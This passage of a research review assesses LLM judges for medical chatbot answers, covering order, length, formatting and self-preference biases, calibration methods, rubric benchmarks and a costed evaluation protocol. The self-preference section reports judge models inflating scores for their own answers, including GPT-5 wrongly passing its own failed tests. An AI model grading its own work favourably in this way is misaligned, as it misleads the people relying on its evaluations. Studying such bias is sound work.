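Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on five judges. The material included 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Soumik also built 375 pairs to isolate particular biases. None of the material was specifically medical.

The table shows GPT-4o's results from spring 2025. In the strategies that use both orders, conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The last column is the share of padded pairs on which GPT-4o chose the longer answer, minus the share on which it chose the shorter one.

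| Strategy | Calls per pair | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, LLMBar | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 65.0% | 73.4% | −0.04 |
| Both orders | 2 | 66.5% | 62.3% | Not given |
| Five scoring criteria | 1 | 64.0% | 71.9% | Not given |
| Step-by-step analysis | 1 | 65.4% | 76.4% | +0.26 |
| Criteria, analysis and both orders | 2 | 65.7% | 65.3% | +0.28 |

On MT-Bench, judging the answers in both orders corrected 39 of GPT-4o's verdicts and made 30 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With 400 comparisons, the study could reliably detect only gains of at least four or five percentage points, so a smaller benefit is possible. Other judges gained more. The combined strategy in the last row raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%.

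Some of the gain from judging both orders may come from having more ties. People declared a tie on 97 of the 400 comparisons, while GPT-4o did so on 14 with the plain prompt. Judging both orders raised its total to 83. Conflicts between GPT-4o's two verdicts were recorded as ties, so they counted as agreement whenever the human verdict was a tie, even if GPT-4o had not declared a tie in either order.

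On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, agreement instead fell by 11 points. Soumik concluded that judging both orders is harmful on such material because ties replace correct verdicts. This conclusion depends on counting every tie as an error, since counting ties as half a win would give the same average score as single runs in random order. In a medical study, a clinician should review the tied pairs, because one of the answers may be dangerous.

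### Why GPT-4o looked almost unbiased

Soumik found negligible position bias in all five judges, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer. This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o changed 24% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

The two studies measured different things. Soumik's position test showed the judge the same answer twice, so the judge could call a tie because the texts were identical. The score also subtracts choices of the second answer from choices of the first, so a bias towards the first answer in some cases can cancel a bias towards the second in others.

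Soumik's data show an order effect when the answers differed. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o picked a winner in 386 comparisons with the plain prompt but in only 308 after judging both orders. Nine verdicts are missing from the second count, so between 69 and 78 of the original winners (18% to 20%) did not hold when the order was swapped. This share is close to the conflict rate on medical answers.

Whether GPT-4o favored longer answers also depended on the prompt. Its score of −0.04 on 50 padded pairs was nearly neutral, with two more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis, the score rose to +0.26, or 13 more verdicts for the longer answer. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may make the longer answer seem more thorough.

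The prompt may partly explain why other studies found signs that GPT-4 favors detailed answers. Zheng and colleagues' template puts the explanation before the verdict, so it resembles the step-by-step prompt more than the plain one. Researchers who add reasoning to improve a judge's agreement with people should therefore retest the judge for length bias.

The padded pairs also have a weakness, because in 16 of the 50 the expanded version, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, was shorter than the original. Soumik handled this by scoring the verdicts according to actual length, but in those 16 pairs the longer text was the original rather than the padded version.

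Formatting affected most of the judges more than order or length did. Four of the five preferred an answer with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same content in plain prose, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. GPT-4o scored only 0.10. Researchers can remove this influence by converting both answers to plain text before judging, which needs no extra calls to the judge.

### Repeating runs

Repeated runs brought only modest gains in the tests by Haldar and Hockenmaier and by Wang and colleagues. Repetition also does not remove a consistent order effect. Using the 11 runs Yagubyan estimated would require 11 times as many calls. None of these three tests used medical answers.

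### Calibrating judges to a few human choices

*DIAL*, a statistical method from September 2026, combines many LLM verdicts with a small number of human ones. It estimates a separate order effect for each judge and removes it. The judges' corrected scores for the competing chatbots then provide a shared scale, which the method stretches or shrinks to fit the human choices:

human score = c × shared LLM score

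The factor c could even be negative if people's preferences ran opposite to the judges'. A weight, λ, determines how much the LLM verdicts count when the method fits the scores:

total loss = loss on human choices + λ × loss on LLM verdicts

"Loss" measures how poorly the scores predict the choices. If λ is zero, the fit uses only the human choices. If λ is very large, the LLM verdicts determine the shared scale and the human choices determine only c. The method selects λ by estimating how well each value would predict a human choice not used in the fit.

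Relying on the LLM scale saves human labels but introduces an error if people rank the chatbots differently. For N chatbots and n human comparisons, the fixed LLM scale is expected to predict human choices better than human data alone when:

n × Δ < (N − 2) ÷ 2

Δ is the extra loss that remains because the LLM scale does not quite fit people's preferences. With 20 chatbots, the right-hand side is 9, so if Δ is 0.01, the LLM scale helps until researchers have about 900 human comparisons. Beyond that, the human data alone do better.

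With two chatbots, the right-hand side is zero. There is only one difference to estimate, and the human choices determine it through c, so the LLM verdicts add nothing to the estimate. The method is therefore useful for ranking many medical chatbots but not for the common type of study that compares a new model with one rival.

The tests used more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, 18 of them open-weight models, on three sets of general questions. In one test, only 5% of the comparisons were in reversed order. Methods that ignored order became clearly worse at predicting human choices, while *DIAL* remained stable. If a judge's order effect is roughly constant, researchers may therefore not need to have it judge every pair in both orders.

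*DIAL* also substantially reduced the number of human labels needed. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 chatbots, it produced good rankings with fewer than 800 human comparisons. Scores based only on human choices needed at least 800 before they could be calculated in every random sample.

Nobody appears to have tested the method on medical answers or clinicians' choices. The method has no term for length and does not model ties, which the doctors in Hosseini and colleagues' benchmark often gave. If all the judges favour longer answers, the shared scale will include that preference, and stretching the scale by c will not remove it.

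### Length control in general chat rankings

The length-controlled win rate needs no extra judge calls because it is a regression on verdicts that researchers already have. Dubois and colleagues tested it by asking the same models for concise, normal and detailed answers. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each version with the baseline's normal answers. The table shows each model's lowest and highest win rate across the three versions.

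| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%–64.3% | 41.9%–51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%–24.6% | 23.0%–23.7% |
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | 9.4%–23.2% | 21.6%–33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%–24.4% | 18.2%–30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%–12.8% | 15.8%–22.0% |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For GPT-4, the range shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. But the relative differences shrank for every model in the table because the win rates rose. Some of the remaining advantage of detailed answers may be deserved.

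Across 38 models, length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is plausible but not certain (p = 0.07).

A metric's agreement with Chatbot Arena votes is weak evidence that it works for medical answers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena users may respond to surface features more than to factual accuracy. If those users also favor long answers for poor reasons, a metric could match their votes and share their bias. No published study seems to have checked length-controlled win rates against clinicians' choices.

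A small medical study would also have trouble fitting the full regression. AlpacaEval had verdicts on more than 120 models for each instruction, so Dubois and colleagues could estimate how difficult each instruction was. With two chatbots and one verdict per question, researchers can't separate a question's difficulty from the quality of the answers, so they would have to leave out the difficulty term.

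### Capping answers and grading sentences

Researchers can also limit the length of answers before the judge sees them. A limit is easy to set, but it does not make the answers equally long. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B to write no more than 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer in their source data. GPT-4's answers averaged 124 tokens and Llama's 170, compared with 106 for physicians. A separate limit of 300 tokens cut off four of Llama's answers, which the researchers had to exclude.

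The main experiment tested whether grading sentences instead of whole answers would reduce the influence of length. It used 100 real patients' questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama. Six physicians graded the 300 answers, with three physicians per answer. They rated the whole answer in one condition and up to six of its sentences separately in the other.

The table gives agreement between the physicians on a three-point scale, measured with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of options. Randolph's kappa can be much higher than Cohen's kappa when most answers are good, so these figures are not comparable with the other kappas for physicians.

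| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Grading answers sentence by sentence also changed which source scored highest for correctness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 when graded whole and 0.99 when graded by sentence. GPT-4's score rose from 0.92 to 0.98, while Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suggest that the graders of whole answers had confused length and elaboration with correctness.

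Another explanation is that grading individual sentences cannot account for everything an answer leaves out. The short ibuprofen answer could get a perfect score on every sentence without mentioning diuretics. A grader who reads the whole answer may reasonably mark it down for that omission. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the longer answers also had different content.

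The low agreement on relevance fits this explanation, since the relevance of a sentence can be hard to judge out of context. Sentence grading therefore seems better for finding false statements than for deciding which answer a patient should receive.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to GPT-4o as a judge. On the three-point scale, instructions to grade sentence by sentence improved its agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks but worsened it on relevance. When the researchers reduced each set of sentence grades to a yes-or-no verdict, agreement fell on all three criteria. On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o could still agree with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

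Physicians took an average of 460 seconds per answer when grading individual sentences, compared with 239 seconds when grading the whole answer. Grading three sentences instead of six reduced the time to about that of grading a whole answer. The ratings from three sentences still correlated with those from all six at above 0.8.

### Rubrics and panels instead of a pairwise choice

Pointwise scoring removes the effect of answer order because the judge sees only one answer at a time. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method with rubrics written by physicians. It contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 different criteria, such as whether an answer tells an unconscious patient's family to seek emergency care. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a script adds up the points. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points.

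MedHELM, another medical benchmark, uses a panel of LLM judges whose scores researchers combine. Li, Akhtar and colleagues give agreement figures for both benchmarks in their review:

| Benchmark | Measure | Judge and clinician | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.572–0.706 | 0.569–0.730 |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |

In both cases, the judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. The intraclass correlations are modest, so the MedHELM result partly reflects how much the clinicians disagreed. Neither figure measures how often a judge would choose the same winner as a clinician.

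F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. In a set of 6,853 HealthBench verdicts used by *MAM-AI* (2026), physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

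Newer judges also differed in strictness on that set. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models marked them as met more often than the physicians. This would matter mainly if researchers compared scores from different judges.

A rubric mainly requires physicians' time. HealthBench has about ten different criteria per conversation, so a similar rubric for 200 questions would need about 2,000. Checking each criterion separately for two answers per question would take 4,000 judge calls. Putting all the criteria for an answer into one prompt would reduce this to 400.

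### Length still affects rubric scores

Longer answers have more room to meet the criteria, so removing the rival does not remove the effect of length. HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, applies a simple correction:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

The length correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. It subtracts 2.94 points out of 100 for each additional 1,000 characters and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

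The correction can change a ranking. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to HealthBench Hard, another set of questions, with a larger penalty of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, so its score fell from about 41.7 to 25.3, which moved it from first of three models to last. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers averaged about 1,700 characters, rose from about 38.9 to 41.2. Claude Opus 5 fell from 38.3 to 32.0.

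A fixed penalty per character treats a warning about kidney damage like any other text of the same length. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made of several AI agents, reports that in a sample of 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, partly because they left out required points. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. The developers then told the system to cut filler but never drug doses or warning signs, and the average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. This alone reduced the penalty by 4.7 points.

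Zhao and colleagues added a safeguard to a similar correction, so that an answer with a safety-critical error kept its score of zero however short it was.

Length does not influence every pointwise score. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), an LLM judge compared answers with verified physician replies to 948 patient questions. Answer length had almost no correlation with score for GPT-5 and a very weak negative correlation for GPT-4o (−0.09). The physician replies may have helped the judge focus on the relevant content. Each correlation covers only one model's answers, so it doesn't show whether a model that writes longer answers has an advantage over one that writes shorter answers.

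### Self-preference without a rival

A judge can also favour its own answers when it grades each answer without a rival to compare it with. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 12 models both to answer HealthBench questions and to grade the answers. For each judge and model, they calculated how far the judge's score differed from a reference score. They subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models so that general strictness or leniency would not count as bias.

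The reference was the majority verdict of five large models from different families acting as judges, rather than the verdict of physicians. Against this reference, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, added almost 11 points out of 100 to its own score. GPT-5 added 4.6 points, while several judges slightly underrated themselves. None of the judges belonged to the GPT-4 family.

Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It also grew with answer length on HealthBench, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. A study that corrects only for length could therefore leave some self-preference in its results.

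Judges still seem to show less self-preference with rubrics than with pairwise choices. The difference was significant on a set of instruction-following tasks with objectively checkable answers, but that comparison included only open-weight judges and no medical questions.

A panel of judges reduces a model's bias toward its own answers but does not eliminate it. On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed tests about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. With a majority vote of five judges from different model families, the ratio fell to about four. Pombal and colleagues also found that the five judges tended to make the same errors, so physicians would still need to check at least some of the verdicts.

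### A protocol for 200 pairs

Suppose researchers want to compare two chatbots on 200 medical questions. They convert the answers to plain text and choose three judge models from different companies, none of which made either chatbot. They record the judges' dated versions and save the prompts and every verdict. Each judge compares every pair of answers three times in each order.

| Design | Calculation | Judge calls |
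|---|---|---|
| One judge, one order, one run | 200 | 200 |
| Both orders | 200 × 2 | 400 |
| Three runs in each order | 200 × 2 × 3 | 1,200 |
| Three judges | 200 × 2 × 3 × 3 | 3,600 |

Using Yagubyan's average of 11 runs in each order would raise the total to 13,200. Three runs are enough to show whether a judge is unstable, and the researchers can add more for pairs where its verdicts vary.

Each judge's verdict in each order is the majority of its three runs, or a tie if all three differ. The results for each judge are four counts: wins for each chatbot in both orders, ties in both orders, and conflicts, where the verdict changes with the order. One judge might have 84 wins for chatbot X, 58 for chatbot Y, 20 ties and 38 conflicts. Counting ties and conflicts as half a win gives X a win rate of 56.5%. Reporting the conflicts separately shows that the judge did not consider those 38 pairs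 equal.

With 200 questions, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is up to seven percentage points, so X's lead in this example could be due to chance. More runs or judges would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The researchers also report the median length of each chatbot's answers and calculate separate win rates for pairs in which X's answer is longer and pairs in which Y's is. If X wins mainly when its answer is longer, the cause could be length bias or better content. If X's answers are nearly always longer, there are too few pairs in which Y's is longer for a regression to compare, and the researchers need clinicians to assess the extra text.

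Three clinicians assess 100 of the pairs without knowing who wrote the answers or what the judges decided. The researchers draw 60 pairs at random and choose another 40 on which the judges disagreed or changed their verdicts. They estimate overall agreement from the random pairs only, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points if agreement is 80%, and use the chosen pairs to help explain the judges' errors. In the random sample, they also count how often each judge and each clinician preferred the longer answer. If the judges preferred it much more often than the clinicians did, the clinicians' verdicts should be the main result.

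The 3,600 judge calls would cost between $2 and $27 at Soumik's 2025 prices, although long medical answers would cost more. The clinicians' 300 comparisons would take about 40 hours at the 239 seconds per answer that Bologna and colleagues measured, and would cost about $1,000 at the study's rate of $25 an hour. Using one run per order instead of three would save at most $18, enough to pay a clinician for about 43 minutes.
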